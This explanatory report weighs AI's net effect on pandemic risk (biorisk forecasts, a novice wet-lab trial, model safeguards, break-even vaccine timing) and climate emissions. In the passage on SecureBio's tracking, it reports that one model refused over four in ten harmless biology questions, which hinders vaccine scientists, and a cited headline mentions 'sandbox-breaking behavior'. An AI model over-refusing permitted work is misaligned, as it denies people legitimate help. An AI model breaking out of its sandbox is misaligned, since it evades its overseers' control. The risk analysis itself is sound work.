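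CEPI is seeking US$2.5 billion for the five years from 2027. According to allAfrica's *CEPI Launches Global Plan to Secure the Future*, it would use the money to develop vaccines and adaptable vaccine technologies, rehearse its networks for an emergency, and secure access to regional factories that could make 1–2 billion doses. If donors provide the money, there will be places to test and produce a vaccine that AI helps to design. Without it, AI may produce a promising candidate within days, but its trial may not start for months.

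## How AI could make pandemics more likely

AI could make pandemics more likely mainly by helping someone who wants to start one. Large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, can explain laboratory work and suggest why an experiment failed. Most people who ask for that help are students and scientists with good reasons. But the same help might let someone who would otherwise lack the skill cause an epidemic.

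No terrorist has yet caused an epidemic with an engineered virus, so researchers can't use past attacks to calculate how much AI adds to the risk. Instead, they measure what a model can do, then estimate how many more people could make a dangerous virus with its help, how many of those people would try, and how many deaths would follow. Each step relies more on opinion than the one before.

### From a test score to a yearly risk

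Much of the evidence comes from tests of knowledge. The Virology Capabilities Test (VCT), for instance, contains questions about how to solve problems that come up in virology experiments. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) describes one way to estimate risk from such test scores, which aren't themselves probabilities. Researchers split a harmful scenario into measurable parts, pick a test relevant to each part, and ask experts what value that part would take if a model reached a given score. Each expert gives a best guess and a range. A formula for calculating risk directly from scores would be better, but without one the method relies on expert judgement, as the nuclear power industry often does.

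Asking experts for the final probability is quicker. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, published in July 2025, describes the largest study of this kind. The institute asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters how likely it was that a human-caused epidemic would kill more than 100,000 people in 2028. It then asked them to answer again, supposing that AI had reached various capabilities.

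The median expert put the risk at 0.3% a year, rising to 1.5% if AI matched the best of five teams of virologists on the VCT. The superforecasters gave similar answers. If those yearly rates lasted a decade, the chance of at least one such epidemic would rise from about 3% to 14%. The extra 1.2 percentage points a year mean at least 1,200 more expected deaths a year, and probably many more, because an epidemic counts only if it kills at least 100,000 people. Like the tournament's forecasts, the 0.3% should already include some of AI's expected effect.

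AI had already reached one of the capabilities that the experts were asked to imagine. The institute and SecureBio, a biosecurity research organisation, found that OpenAI's o3 model matched a top team of virologists on the VCT in April 2025. The median respondent had not expected this until after 2030, according to the abstract of the full study, *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*.

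Forecasters don't appear to think the yearly risk is now 1.5%. After o3's result, the institute asked 77 people a nearly identical question for a different project, and their median answer was again 0.3%, though the comparison is rough because the participants and wording differed. One likely explanation is that people who imagine AI passing a hard test years early also imagine fast progress in everything else. Their 1.5% would then reflect the risk from all of that progress, with only part of it due to the skill the test measures.

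In a separate scenario, the institute asked the experts to suppose that AI had enabled half of non-experts to synthesise influenza virus. This raised their median forecast to 1.25%. The forecast fell to 0.4% if AI companies also protected their models against jailbreaks (prompts that bypass a model's restrictions) and the law required synthesis screening, in which makers of synthetic DNA and RNA check customers and their orders. On those medians, the safeguards would remove 0.85 of the 0.95 percentage points that AI had added, or about 89%.

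That result is encouraging, but it assumes demanding safeguards, including a rule that the most advanced models must stay proprietary so that outsiders cannot copy and alter them. In 2026, anyone can download capable models and remove their protections.

### A chain of six estimates

Righetti (2025), in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, a report for the AI policy research group GovAI, works through the steps that the institute's experts had to combine in their heads. He considers only one kind of attack, in which a single person or a very small group makes a virus in order to cause an epidemic. His model multiplies six quantities:

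expected deaths a year = number of people × share able to make a virus in a laboratory × share whom nobody would catch or stop × share who would try that year × chance that an attack becomes an epidemic × deaths if it does

An epidemic here means an outbreak that kills at least 10,000 people. Righetti estimated the quantities from past terrorist attacks, comparable events in other fields, a forecasting survey and interviews with specialists. He then ran simulations to see how the uncertainties combined.

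To estimate AI's effect, he supposed that it had crossed two thresholds: a trial had shown that AI enabled an extra 10 in every 100 science graduates to make a virus as complex as influenza, and expert judges had rated AI-assisted attack plans as satisfactory. Six specialists and five superforecasters reviewed his work and gave their own estimates.

| Median (90% interval) | Before AI crosses the thresholds | After, with no new safeguards |
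|---|---|---|
| Yearly probability, Righetti | 0.15% (0.02–1.4%) | 1.0% (0.15–13%) |
| Yearly probability, reviewers | 0.1% (0.01–1%) | 0.6% (0.1–3.3%) |
| Expected deaths a year, Righetti | 2,000 (146–35,000) | 14,000 (1,200–305,000) |
| Expected deaths a year, reviewers | 2,000 (100–68,000) | 8,000 (550–250,000) |

In this scenario, the number of people able to make a virus rises elevenfold, from 89,000 to 981,000, but the probability of an epidemic rises only sevenfold, mainly because Righetti thinks people with less training are less likely to try. He also assumes that AI does not make an attack deadlier or more likely to spread. If AI also helped to find more dangerous viruses, his estimate of expected deaths would rise to about 50,000 a year.

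The "before" and "after" intervals are so wide that they overlap. The reviewers had also read a draft of Righetti's reasoning before giving their own numbers, so their agreement is weaker support than independent estimates would be. Among the six specialists alone, median expected deaths rose only from 5,000 to 7,000.

The central figures may still be too low for weighing harms against benefits, because they are medians. That comparison should use the average number of deaths, which a small chance of very bad outcomes pulls upwards. If the uncertainty is log-normal, a common assumption for quantities spread this widely, the averages are about four times the medians, or roughly 8,000 deaths a year before AI crosses the thresholds and 58,000 after (arithmetic).

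The model also leaves out states, larger groups and laboratory accidents, so even a very low result would not mean engineered pandemics are unlikely overall.

### A trial in a real laboratory

Researchers can directly test whether AI helps beginners with this kind of work by using safe materials. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports such a test with 153 people who had little laboratory experience. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants worked without guidance on five tasks that stood in for the stages of making a virus. They were randomly assigned to two groups. One group of 76 could use only the internet, while the other 77 could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety filters switched off. The staff who assessed the results did not know which group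 each sample came from.

The main outcome was whether participants completed all three central tasks. Four people with AI did (5.2%), compared with five without it (6.6%), and the difference was not statistically significant. The AI group did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks, but none of those differences was significant either. The largest was in growing cells, where 68.8% succeeded with AI and 55.3% without. People with AI also tended to get further through the tasks before they stopped.

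So few people finished that Hong and colleagues pooled all five tasks to get a more sensitive estimate. The pooled estimate is that AI makes success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The interval includes 1, so AI may have had no effect. They chose this analysis after the trial, so it deserves less weight than the one they had planned.

The trial's null result does not rule out that AI doubled beginners' odds of success, because the trial would probably have missed an effect of that size. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. The actual rates were much lower, so the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling in the odds and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling.

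The trial does count against larger effects. The 95% interval calculated from its results, using Newcombe's formula for comparing two percentages, runs from about 10 percentage points worse with AI to 7 points better. Righetti's laboratory threshold is a 10-point improvement, which falls outside that range, so models from mid-2025 had probably not crossed it. The comparison is inexact because his threshold allows three months and requires people to carry out the whole process, whereas Hong and colleagues supplied the materials and split the work into separate tasks.

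The trial also can't show what a trained biologist could do with AI, or what a beginner could do with a model from 2026. Hong and colleagues warn against using the results as an estimate of the worst case.

### How forecasters took the result

The 77 forecasters mentioned earlier had predicted the trial's outcome. Parry, Williams and colleagues report in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* that the median forecast was 12% success without AI and 27% with it. If 27% had been right, about 21 people with AI would have finished, instead of four. The virologists were the least accurate, with medians of 30% and 40%, and the superforecasters were the most accurate.

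AI passed the VCT years before forecasters expected, but it helped beginners in the laboratory much less than they expected. Both errors are reasons to be careful with any estimate of risk based directly on a test score.

Of the 65 people who answered again after seeing the results, 26 lowered their forecast of a large human-caused outbreak, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it. The median forecast fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. Parry and colleagues included laboratory accidents in their definition of such an outbreak, so the forecasts covered more than the risk of AI helping attackers.

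The forecasters also considered a hypothetical repeat of the trial in which 25% succeeded with AI and 5% without. That fivefold difference raised their median forecast only from 0.3% to 0.7%, so they evidently think other obstacles would still stop most attackers. They also did not expect such a result soon. Their median forecast for the success rate with AI was 7% in a 2026 repeat and 11% in a 2030 repeat.

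### Practical skill or bad advice

*The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024) makes the sceptics' case. It concludes that, on the evidence available then, public LLMs added no meaningful risk beyond what the internet already provided. Information is also not enough to cause harm, because someone must still make a pathogen and release it. Many sceptics add that laboratory work depends on tacit knowledge, which people learn through practice and find hard to put into words.

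The trial seems to support them. Participants with AI rated YouTube as more helpful than any of the models, and in the cell-growing task, those who used AI more did no better than those who used it less. If a lack of practical skill held the AI group back, better models may not change much.

*Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) offers a different explanation. Researchers from SecureBio and the think tank RAND reviewed the participants' notebooks and their conversations with the models. In the DNA-assembly task, the original analysis had counted 56 people in the AI group as requesting the right materials, but only 12 succeeded, which suggested a lack of hands-on skill. The notebooks showed that many of the 56 had also requested wrong materials and then used them. Only 29 people had combined the right materials with the right method in their last attempt.

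Twelve successes out of 29 is 41%, nearly double the 21% implied by the original count. The 41% figure is probably too high for beginners in general, because people who chose well may also have been more skilled with their hands. But Rodriguez and colleagues found that the models had often given wrong advice, and that 2026 models no longer make several of the same mistakes. To the extent that bad advice held people back, newer models will already have reduced the problem.

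In *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier*, Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026) argue that people use the term "tacit knowledge" for skills that vary widely in difficulty. Beginners can learn basic manual techniques in days or weeks, while diagnosing an unfamiliar failure takes years of experience. They accept that expert judgement is a barrier but think biosecurity professionals rely too much on the assumption that the basic skills are hard to learn.

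The trial partly supports them. Hong and colleagues had expected growing cells to be difficult because it depends on practical skill, yet more than half the people without AI succeeded at it. The other two central tasks proved harder than expected, which partly supports the sceptics.

The evidence that LLMs help beginners is much stronger for computer-based tasks. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) reports that beginners answered over 17% of questions correctly with LLMs, versus about 5% without them. Their odds of a correct answer were 4.16 times as high with LLMs (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87). On the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT), beginners averaged 28% with LLMs and 5% without them.

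These results are consistent with the laboratory trial, because answering a question correctly is different from carrying out the work. But they make it more important to repeat the trial with current models. No comparable trial with 2026 models had appeared by early November.

### What developers report

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, publishes a system card with each release, describing how it tested the model and what it concluded about the dangers. It uses two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons: CB-1 for help with making known weapons, and CB-2 for help with new ones. CB-1 roughly matches Righetti's main scenario, and CB-2 roughly matches his worse one, in which AI also helps to find more dangerous viruses.

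In June 2026, Anthropic treated Claude Mythos 5 as having reached CB-1 but not CB-2, which it called "a much less clear judgment than for previous models". It said that without safeguards the model could significantly help well-resourced attackers. It judged, with some uncertainty, that the smaller Claude Sonnet 5 gave only limited help to people who otherwise lacked the ability. In July, it treated Claude Opus 5 as having reached CB-1 but not CB-2.

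Anthropic then revised the threshold for new weapons, according to its *Risk Report* (August 2026). Its judgements from before and after the revision may therefore not be fully comparable.

Mythos 5.2, released in November, also stayed below CB-2. The blogger thezvi quotes the test results in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*. In two research scenarios, 13 and 14 of the 16 participants said they could not have finished in the 16 hours allowed without the model. Graders estimated that the work would have taken 15 working days without it, up from 8.4 for an earlier model. But no report had ever scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and the model rated its ideas as more original than they were. Thezvi agrees that the model is below CB-2 but complains that Anthropic has not made clear what score would have crossed the threshold.

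A model can reach CB-1 without raising the risk to Righetti's 1.0%. Anthropic has tended to act before it had firm evidence, as Último Segundo's *Anthropic bloqueia tentativas de criar armas biológicas com IA* (2026) describes. In a 2024 experiment with basic laboratory procedures, the company found no evidence that Claude helped. In a later planning exercise lasting up to two days, people using Claude Opus 4 scored higher and made fewer important errors than people with only the internet. Anthropic then introduced stricter protections because it could no longer rule out that the model would help people with basic scientific training. Being unable to rule out a risk is a reasonable basis for a precaution, but it is weaker evidence than a measured effect.

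The risk from these capabilities also depends on safeguards. The public version of Mythos 5.2, called Fable 5.2, blocks most biology research tasks and passes them to an older model, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). Organisations can apply for access to the less restricted version. In early testing, Fable 5.2 blocked about 40% fewer biology requests than its predecessor, though Anthropic says the protection is as strong as before.

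Outside checks suggest that these protections need regular monitoring. SecureBio's *Longitudinal Tracking of BioTIER Performance* (2026) describes a set of 542 biology questions, some harmless and some hazardous, that SecureBio now regularly puts to many companies' models. The same model can respond differently to the same question on different days, although most models' results barely changed between early October and early November. The share of harmless questions that one Anthropic model answered rose from about 37% to about 57%. It still refused more than four in ten of them, which hinders scientists working on vaccines and treatments.

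Screening is the other measure in the experts' 0.4% scenario. The United States has recently imposed new rules on ordering synthetic DNA, according to Homeland Security Newswire's *Our Picks*.

### Who would try

Sceptics can also point out that very few people want to cause an epidemic. Righetti agrees, and says the two main sources of uncertainty in his baseline estimate are the rate at which trained biologists would try to cause one and how deadly the worst epidemics would be.

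The rarity of past attempts may not be a safe guide, though, because the difficulty may have deterred some people, and more of them might try if AI made success more likely. In Righetti's model, the effects of greater ability and greater willingness multiply. Raising science graduates' success rate in the laboratory to 10% leaves expected deaths below 10,000 a year, and raising their willingness to one in a million leaves them below 33,000. Doing both raises them above 100,000. However, Righetti notes that COVID-19 does not seem to have made biological weapons more attractive to ISIS or al-Qaeda.

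In September 2026, Anthropic said it had blocked attempts to use its models for research that could have led to biological weapons (ABC News, *Anthropic says it blocked misuse of AI*, 2026). According to Enikos' *New York Times* summary, published the same month, some requests about pathogens appeared to come from state laboratories. This evidence about intent comes from the company itself, and making a suspicious request is far from making a weapon. But if the reports are right, the people behind those requests were neither beginners, like the participants in the laboratory trial, nor lone attackers, like those in Righetti's model.

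The same summary quotes Drew Endy, a synthetic biologist at Stanford University, who thinks today's chatbots have had a relatively limited net effect on biosecurity risk. He expects this could change as specialised biology models improve. These models learn directly from DNA and other biological data, and some can already design viruses that have never existed in nature. Righetti's estimate of about 50,000 deaths a year comes closest to covering such models, because it assumes AI helps attackers find more dangerous viruses, but it counts only attacks by individuals and very small groups.

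## The net effect on pandemic risk

AI reduces pandemic deaths overall if the vaccines and treatments it helps develop save more people than AI-assisted attackers kill. Natural pandemics kill so many people on average that a small improvement in fighting them would outweigh a large increase in deaths from bioterrorism. The balance looks much worse for the rare pandemics that could end civilisation, because very little of the risk of those comes from nature.

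### The break-even point

Madhav, Oppenheim and colleagues, in *Estimated Future Mortality from Pathogens of Epidemic and Pandemic Potential*, simulated 100,000 versions of the coming year to estimate how often pandemics start and how many people they kill. They put average deaths from pandemic influenza and new coronaviruses at 2.5 million a year. But in nine years out of ten, no new outbreak kills more than about 1,400 people. Each year has a 4.2% chance of starting a pandemic that kills at least 10 million, and the chance of at least one such pandemic starting over a decade is 35%.

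In Righetti's main scenario, AI adds about 12,000 expected deaths a year by helping lone attackers. AI would offset these if it cut the 2.5 million expected deaths a year from natural pandemics by about 0.5%.

This comparison understates AI's added risk because the 12,000 figure comes from medians, while the 2.5 million is an average. On the averages implied by Righetti's ranges, AI adds about 50,000 deaths a year, which raises the break-even point to 2%.

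The table repeats the calculation with higher estimates. Its last column converts each cut into the equivalent number of days of earlier vaccination, using Barnsley and colleagues' model of COVID-19. In the model's rapid reopening scenario, starting vaccination 232 days earlier averted about 39% of deaths, or 0.17% per day.

| Estimate of AI's effect | Added deaths a year | Cut in natural pandemic deaths needed | Days of earlier vaccination needed |
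|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewers' median | 6,000 | 0.2% | 1 |
| Righetti's median | 12,000 | 0.5% | 3 |
| Righetti's average | 50,000 | 2% | 12 |
| Average if AI also helps find deadlier viruses | 200,000 | 8% | 47 |
| Reviewers' upper end | 248,000 | 10% | 58 |
| Righetti's upper end | 303,000 | 12% | 71 |
| Upper end if AI also helps find deadlier viruses | 982,000 | 39% | 231 |

The break-even figures and averages come from arithmetic. The upper ends are the tops of the 90% intervals minus the 2,000 deaths expected without such AI.

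Saving twelve days seems achievable, since Pfizer credits a single piece of data-checking software with saving more than that. The 56 days that AI might save on a 250-day timeline would be enough for every row above the one for the upper ends. The last row would require saving almost all of the 232 days, so AI alone would have to deliver the 100-day vaccine.

If natural pandemics cause fewer deaths, AI has to prevent a larger share of them to offset the deaths it adds. *Pandemic risk* (Fan, Jamison and Summers, 2017) put expected deaths from pandemic influenza at about 720,000 a year. On that figure, AI would have to prevent 7% of natural deaths to offset 50,000 added deaths a year, and even preventing all of them would not offset 982,000. But that estimate leaves out coronaviruses, and Madhav and colleagues now put expected deaths from influenza alone at 1.6 million a year.

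Madhav and colleagues regard even their 2.5 million as a lower bound, since they modelled only some of the pathogens that could cause a pandemic. But their projections leave out future improvements in vaccines and surveillance, some of which would happen without AI. If progress without AI halved deaths from natural pandemics, the break-even point would double from 2% to 4%. Madhav and colleagues expect these deaths to rise instead, because people are coming into more contact with animals that carry new viruses.

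### A few huge pandemics decide the average

Most of the expected deaths come from pandemics far larger than COVID-19. In Madhav and colleagues' simulations, the 1.4% of outbreaks that killed more than 50 million people accounted for 68% of all deaths. This is a heavy-tailed distribution, in which rare, extreme events contribute so much to the average that typical events are a poor guide to it.

The evidence on faster vaccines comes from COVID-19, which is among the pandemics that killed up to 50 million people. If AI's vaccines worked in pandemics of that size but made no difference in larger ones, they would have to prevent about 6% of deaths in the smaller pandemics to reduce total deaths by 2%. Vaccines would then need to arrive 37 days sooner, rather than 12 (arithmetic). Vaccine makers might well struggle in a very severe pandemic. Madhav and colleagues warn that such a pandemic could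 cause society to collapse, although it could also prompt much stronger efforts to stop the spread.

Combining the two sources creates a bigger problem, because the favourable result then compares severe natural pandemics with much milder engineered ones. Madhav and colleagues' figures work out to an average of about 37 million deaths for natural pandemics that kill over 80,000 people. Righetti assumes about 2.5 million deaths for an epidemic started by a lone attacker.

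If engineered epidemics were as deadly on average as natural ones, the two risks could be compared by probability alone. In Righetti's main scenario, AI adds 0.9 percentage points to the yearly chance of an epidemic. The yearly chance of a natural pandemic that kills over 80,000 people is 6.8%. To offset the added risk, AI would then have to prevent about 13% of deaths from natural pandemics, which would require vaccination 78 days earlier (our calculation). The comparison is rough because Righetti uses a lower threshold, counting any epidemic that kills at least 10,000.

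Righetti has some reason to assume milder epidemics. The forecasters he cites thought a human-caused epidemic was much less likely to kill over 100 million people than the historical record of natural ones would imply. He suggests that a virus that deadly may be hard to design. But someone trying to kill people is unlikely to choose a mild disease. The break-even point for lone attackers is therefore probably between 2% and 13%, well above the original 0.5%.

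### Other attackers and weaker defences

The calculation leaves out governments, larger groups and laboratory accidents. Williams reports that the superforecasters in the 2022 tournament expected states to carry out 0.15 bioweapon attacks that each killed over 100,000 people by 2050, and everyone else to carry out 0.038. If AI increased both kinds of attack in the same proportion, and they were equally deadly, the added deaths would be about five times those from non-state attacks alone. That would raise the break-even point from 2% to about 10%.

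This probably overstates the effect, since governments already employ trained biologists and would gain less from an AI tutor. The biorisk experts' median forecast was zero attacks of this size from either source. Many forecasters also doubted that states would want a weapon they couldn't aim.

The break-even figures also leave out the lives AI could save from engineered epidemics. On Righetti's figures, this omission hardly matters. If AI's countermeasures prevented a tenth of the 58,000 deaths a year that his ranges imply on average, the break-even point would fall only from 2% to 1.8% (my calculation). The omission matters much more if engineered epidemics become common or very deadly.

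Those are also the cases where the countermeasures may work least well. An attacker can choose a pathogen that existing vaccines don't protect against, and prototype vaccines mostly target viruses that scientists expect to spread naturally. Several tournament forecasters thought creating dangerous pathogens would be easier than defending against them.

Defence against engineered pathogens matters most for preventing extinction by disease. Engineered pathogens are between five and six times as likely as natural ones to end humanity by 2100 on the superforecasters' median estimates, and a hundred times as likely on the experts'. So even if AI removed all the extinction risk from natural pathogens, an 18% rise in the risk from engineered ones would cancel the gain on the superforecasters' figures, and a 1% rise would cancel it on the experts'. AI could therefore save millions of people from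 natural pandemics and still make extinction by disease more likely.

### Clancy's model of faster science

Weighing ordinary deaths against extinction requires a common unit, and *The Returns to Science In the Presence of Technological Risks* (Clancy, 2024) comes closest to providing one. Matt Clancy, then a research fellow at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, asked whether speeding up science is worthwhile if it also brings forward a "time of perils", in which small groups or even individuals can engineer deadly viruses. His model covers science in general and leaves out the dangers of AI itself, so it can't settle whether AI is worth having. But it involves the same trade-off between steady benefits and a small chance of disaster.

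He begins with a parent whose child will be born just as the time of perils starts. An extra year of science beforehand means one more year of danger. If the added chance of dying in that year is d, the cost is d times two lifetimes, because a child who dies never has the grandchild. In return, science gives the grandchild a slightly better life. Clancy estimates that higher income improves it by 0.125% and better health by 0.261%. The two sides balance when:

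d = (0.125% + 0.261%) ÷ 2 ≈ 0.2%

His fuller models add population growth, long delays before science pays off, and a 2% chance each year that the world changes too much for past trends to apply. The break-even point in these models is 0.13–0.15% added mortality a year. In a world of about 8 billion people, the higher figure means about 12 million extra deaths a year, more than the roughly 10 million excess deaths that COVID-19 caused in 2021.

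Clancy calculated that the tournament's forecasts imply added mortality of 0.0021% a year for the superforecasters and 0.0385% for the experts. Both are well below the break-even point, so faster science does more good than harm if extinction is impossible.

Twelve million is also a thousand times the 12,000 deaths that AI adds under Righetti's medians. The break-even points differ so much largely because Clancy counts all of science's benefits to health and income, so faster science could pass his test even if it increased pandemic deaths.

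Extinction changes the result because it also destroys the future. Clancy measures the value of that future in years of the present world's total wellbeing. In his more realistic model of health, an extra year of science is worth only 0.02 to 0.03 of such a year, or 8 to 11 days (calculated from his results). Faster science does more harm than good if the added extinction risk, multiplied by the value of the future, exceeds that benefit.

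The experts' forecasts imply an extinction risk of 0.02286% for each year of the time of perils, and the superforecasters' imply 0.00016%, about 140 times less. If the future is worth 1,000 years of present wellbeing, multiplying by these risks gives an expected loss of 0.23 years on the experts' forecasts, roughly ten times the gain from science, and 0.0016 years on the superforecasters', about a twentieth of the gain. Across Clancy's two models, faster science stops being worthwhile once the future is worth about 95–500 years of present wellbeing on the experts' forecasts, or 19,000–91,000 years on the superforecasters'.

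Even a modest estimate of how long civilisation will last exceeds 95 years. Someone who expects it to last a few more centuries would reject faster science if they trusted the experts' forecasts, at least in the more realistic model, but accept it if they trusted the superforecasters'. Someone who sees even a tiny chance of humanity settling the galaxy might reject it under either set of forecasts, because the possible population is so large.

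### Whose forecasts to use

Clancy thinks there is about a three in four chance that the superforecasters are closer to the truth. One of his reasons is that participants who best predicted other people's forecasts also gave lower extinction risks. This is weak evidence, because people with typical views may find it easier to guess what others think, whether or not those views are right.

His evidence of general pessimism is better. The third of participants who worried most about AI put the chance of a natural disaster, such as an asteroid or supervolcano, killing a tenth of humanity by 2100 at 0.14%, while the least worried third put it at 0.01%. Knowing more about AI shouldn't change someone's estimate of natural disasters, so the gap suggests that the most worried group was more pessimistic in general.

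He also cites an earlier exercise in which specialists forecast how many biological attacks would happen between 2013 and 2022. Their middle estimates add up to 2.75 attacks and their lowest to 1.23, but apparently only one happened. That favours lower forecasts, though one decade of small attacks is little evidence about the risk of extinction.

Clancy allows for two more ways in which faster science might not add to extinction risk, and estimates about a 6% chance that this risk makes faster science a mistake. He doesn't treat this as a final verdict, because he distrusts models that go so far beyond experience. But a 6% chance of the experts' extinction risk still outweighs the benefits if the future is worth more than about 2,000 years of present wellbeing (simple arithmetic that ignores any chance that faster science lowers the risk). People who place a very high value on the long-run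 future therefore still face this problem even if they prefer the superforecasters' estimates.

### Why the order of arrival matters

In Clancy's model, the danger begins in about 15 years, while the benefits of today's science take 74 years to reach the average person, because research takes about 20 years to become technology and another 54 to spread around the world. An engineered virus could spread in weeks. AI-designed vaccines should arrive much sooner than the benefits of basic research, but they still need trials, factories and delivery.

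Suppose attackers using AI add 50,000 expected deaths a year from the start, and AI countermeasures later cut natural pandemic deaths by 5%, saving 125,000 people a year. Over 20 years, the attacks would add a million expected deaths. The countermeasures would need eight years to save that many people, so AI would break even only if they were working by year 12, even though they save more people each year than the attacks kill.

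In Clancy's model, timing has little effect on the break-even point for ordinary deaths. If the time of perils started next year instead of in 15 years, the break-even point would fall only from about 0.15% to 0.13%. Timing matters more for extinction, because a defence that arrives afterwards is useless.

Clancy also considers the possibility that slowing science can no longer delay the danger, because researchers may already have published the necessary discoveries and AI only has to make them usable. In that case, faster science doesn't bring the danger forward and is worthwhile at any level of risk. This is a good defence of basic research but not of AI, because AI would then start the time of perils.

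The best argument for going faster is that progress could also end the danger sooner. Clancy notes that research funding tends to follow the diseases that kill the most people, and that scientists turned to COVID-19 very quickly. The experts' forecasts, excluding scenarios in which AI transforms the world, fit this view. They imply that the yearly risk of an engineered pandemic killing over 1% of humanity rises to 0.41% between 2030 and 2050, then falls to 0.13%.

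If the dangerous period would normally run from year 10 to year 40, 25% faster progress would move it to years 8 to 32 and shorten it from 30 years to 24. This assumes that defences speed up as much as threats do. If defences depend on factories, funding and international agreements that AI can't speed up, the period would run from year 8 to year 40 and last 32 years. All these figures are arithmetic based on the assumed dates and rate of progress.

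### Findings that would change the sign

A repeat of the laboratory trial with current models would be especially useful. The break-even figures for lone attackers assume that AI has crossed Righetti's thresholds, which the mid-2025 models probably had not. If newer models also give beginners little help, AI may add so few deaths that getting a vaccine a day or two sooner would offset them. If they help beginners a lot, the net effect depends heavily on how deadly engineered epidemics are. Saving 56 days would easily outweigh Righetti's average of 50,000 added deaths, but it would not be enough if those epidemics were as deadly as natural ones.

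Safeguards could matter even more. In an influenza scenario that the Forecasting Research Institute put to experts, strong safeguards cut AI's addition to the yearly risk of a large human-caused epidemic from 0.95 percentage points to 0.1. If those epidemics were as deadly as natural ones, AI would have to prevent about 14% of natural pandemic deaths to offset the added risk without the safeguards, but only 1.5% with them. That would mean bringing vaccination forward by 82 days without the safeguards, or nine days with them (our calculation).

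AI's net effect on extinction risk depends on whether it improves defences against engineered pathogens enough to offset earlier exposure to them. Clancy calculates that research which brings the time of perils forward by a year would have to lower the yearly extinction risk throughout that period by about 2% to compensate. An ordinary year of science lowers normal mortality by about 0.26%, so AI would have to reduce the extinction risk from engineered pathogens by nearly eight times that percentage.

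## The net effect on climate change

AI lowers climate risk if people use it to avoid more emissions than it causes. Public concern focuses on data centres' electricity use, which is the easiest part of AI's effect to measure. But if AI speeds up economic growth, people will probably buy and travel more, and the extra emissions could exceed those of all the data centres.

### Emissions from data centres

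The International Energy Agency (IEA) estimates in *Key Questions on Energy and AI* (2026) that data centres used 485 terawatt-hours (TWh) of electricity in 2025, slightly more than 1.5% of the world's total. It expects them to use about 950 TWh in 2030, or around 3%.

The IEA estimates data centres' electricity use by multiplying the number of servers that manufacturers ship by the power each one draws, allowing for idle time, and then adding the electricity for cooling and other equipment. This works fairly well for the next few years, because shortages of memory chips, transformers and grid connections limit how fast companies can build. The IEA's range for 2035 is much wider, from 700 to 1,700 TWh.

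One reason is that the energy needed for a given AI task has recently fallen at least tenfold a year, while people have been giving AI much harder tasks. If simple AI text queries replaced every internet search, they would use less than 4 TWh a year. But making a video or running an AI agent on a long job can take hundreds or thousands of times as much energy as a simple query.

The IEA's *AI and climate change* (2025) puts emissions from data centres' electricity at about 180 million tonnes (Mt) of carbon dioxide a year, or 0.5% of all emissions from burning fuel. The IEA now expects about 350 Mt in 2035, some 2% of emissions from electricity generation. If companies adopt AI rapidly, the figure could reach 500 Mt, according to an article by IEA analysts in RiEnergia.

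AI accounts for only part of the 350 Mt, because data centres also handle payments, websites and stored files. AI-focused centres used roughly a third of data centres' electricity in 2025 and should use about half in 2030. But the IEA counts only electricity. *Code, carbon, kilowatts*, a study by the insurer Allianz, also counts hardware manufacturing and puts the 2025 footprint at 286 Mt, 57% more than the IEA's estimates suggest.

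AI's emissions could also keep growing long after 2035. In the baseline scenario of *Scenario-based forecasting of the global energy demand and carbon footprint*, they are 16.6 times their 2024 level in 2050. If AI caused a third of data centres' 180 million tonnes of emissions in 2024, that would work out to about 1 billion tonnes in 2050.

### Gas plants and clean-power contracts

The IEA expects renewables to supply more than a third of data centres' electricity in 2030, gas about 30% and coal about 20%. Some of the gas power will come from plants built on site. Grid connections can take five to ten years, so developers in the United States have planned many private gas plants.

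Most of these projects may never operate. The IEA tracked 50 gigawatts (GW) of them by satellite, and in February 2026 builders had not started preparing land for three-quarters of that capacity. Gas turbines are scarce, and they fail often enough that a site needs 30–70% more capacity than its demand. The IEA thinks 15–27 GW of on-site gas might power data centres by 2030.

Even 27 GW of gas turbines would add only around 19 Mt of carbon dioxide a year compared with taking the same electricity from the American grid, leaving out methane leaks. Running at 70% of capacity, the turbines would generate about 166 TWh a year. At the 40% efficiency that the IEA assumes, they would emit about 500 grams of carbon dioxide per kilowatt-hour, or roughly 83 Mt a year. Generating the same electricity on the grid would emit about 64 Mt, at the 384 grams per kilowatt-hour that Allianz reports. A bigger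 worry is that a gas plant built in 2028 could still be running in the 2050s, when the grid should be much cleaner.

Technology companies also signed about 40% of all corporate contracts for renewable power in 2025. Such a contract reduces emissions only if it leads to the building of a plant that would not otherwise exist. MIT Sloan's *Will AI derail global climate goals?* (2026) describes a company that claimed its new data centre would use only carbon-free power, bought from an existing nuclear plant. The plant's output did not grow, so households and businesses had to get their electricity from elsewhere on the grid, where gas and coal generate nearly 60% of the power. Total emissions rose, although the company's accounts showed none from the data centre.

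### How much AI could cut

Enabled cuts are emissions that other parts of the economy avoid by using AI. The IEA estimates that wide use of existing AI applications could cut carbon dioxide emissions by 1,400 Mt in 2035. Axios' *Fears of AI speeding up climate change "overstated"* (2025) reports that this equals around 5% of energy-related emissions.

The IEA got this figure by taking savings from documented cases and estimating the effect if whole sectors achieved them. For instance, a better fuel mix can make cement production over 2% more efficient, better routes and driving can save 5–10% of a vehicle's energy, and better control of heating and cooling can save about 10% of a building's energy. The estimate leaves out breakthroughs AI might produce.

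The potential cut is four times the 350 Mt that data centres are likely to emit in 2035. So AI would offset data centres' emissions if businesses achieved 25% of that cut, or about 36% if data centres emitted 500 Mt.

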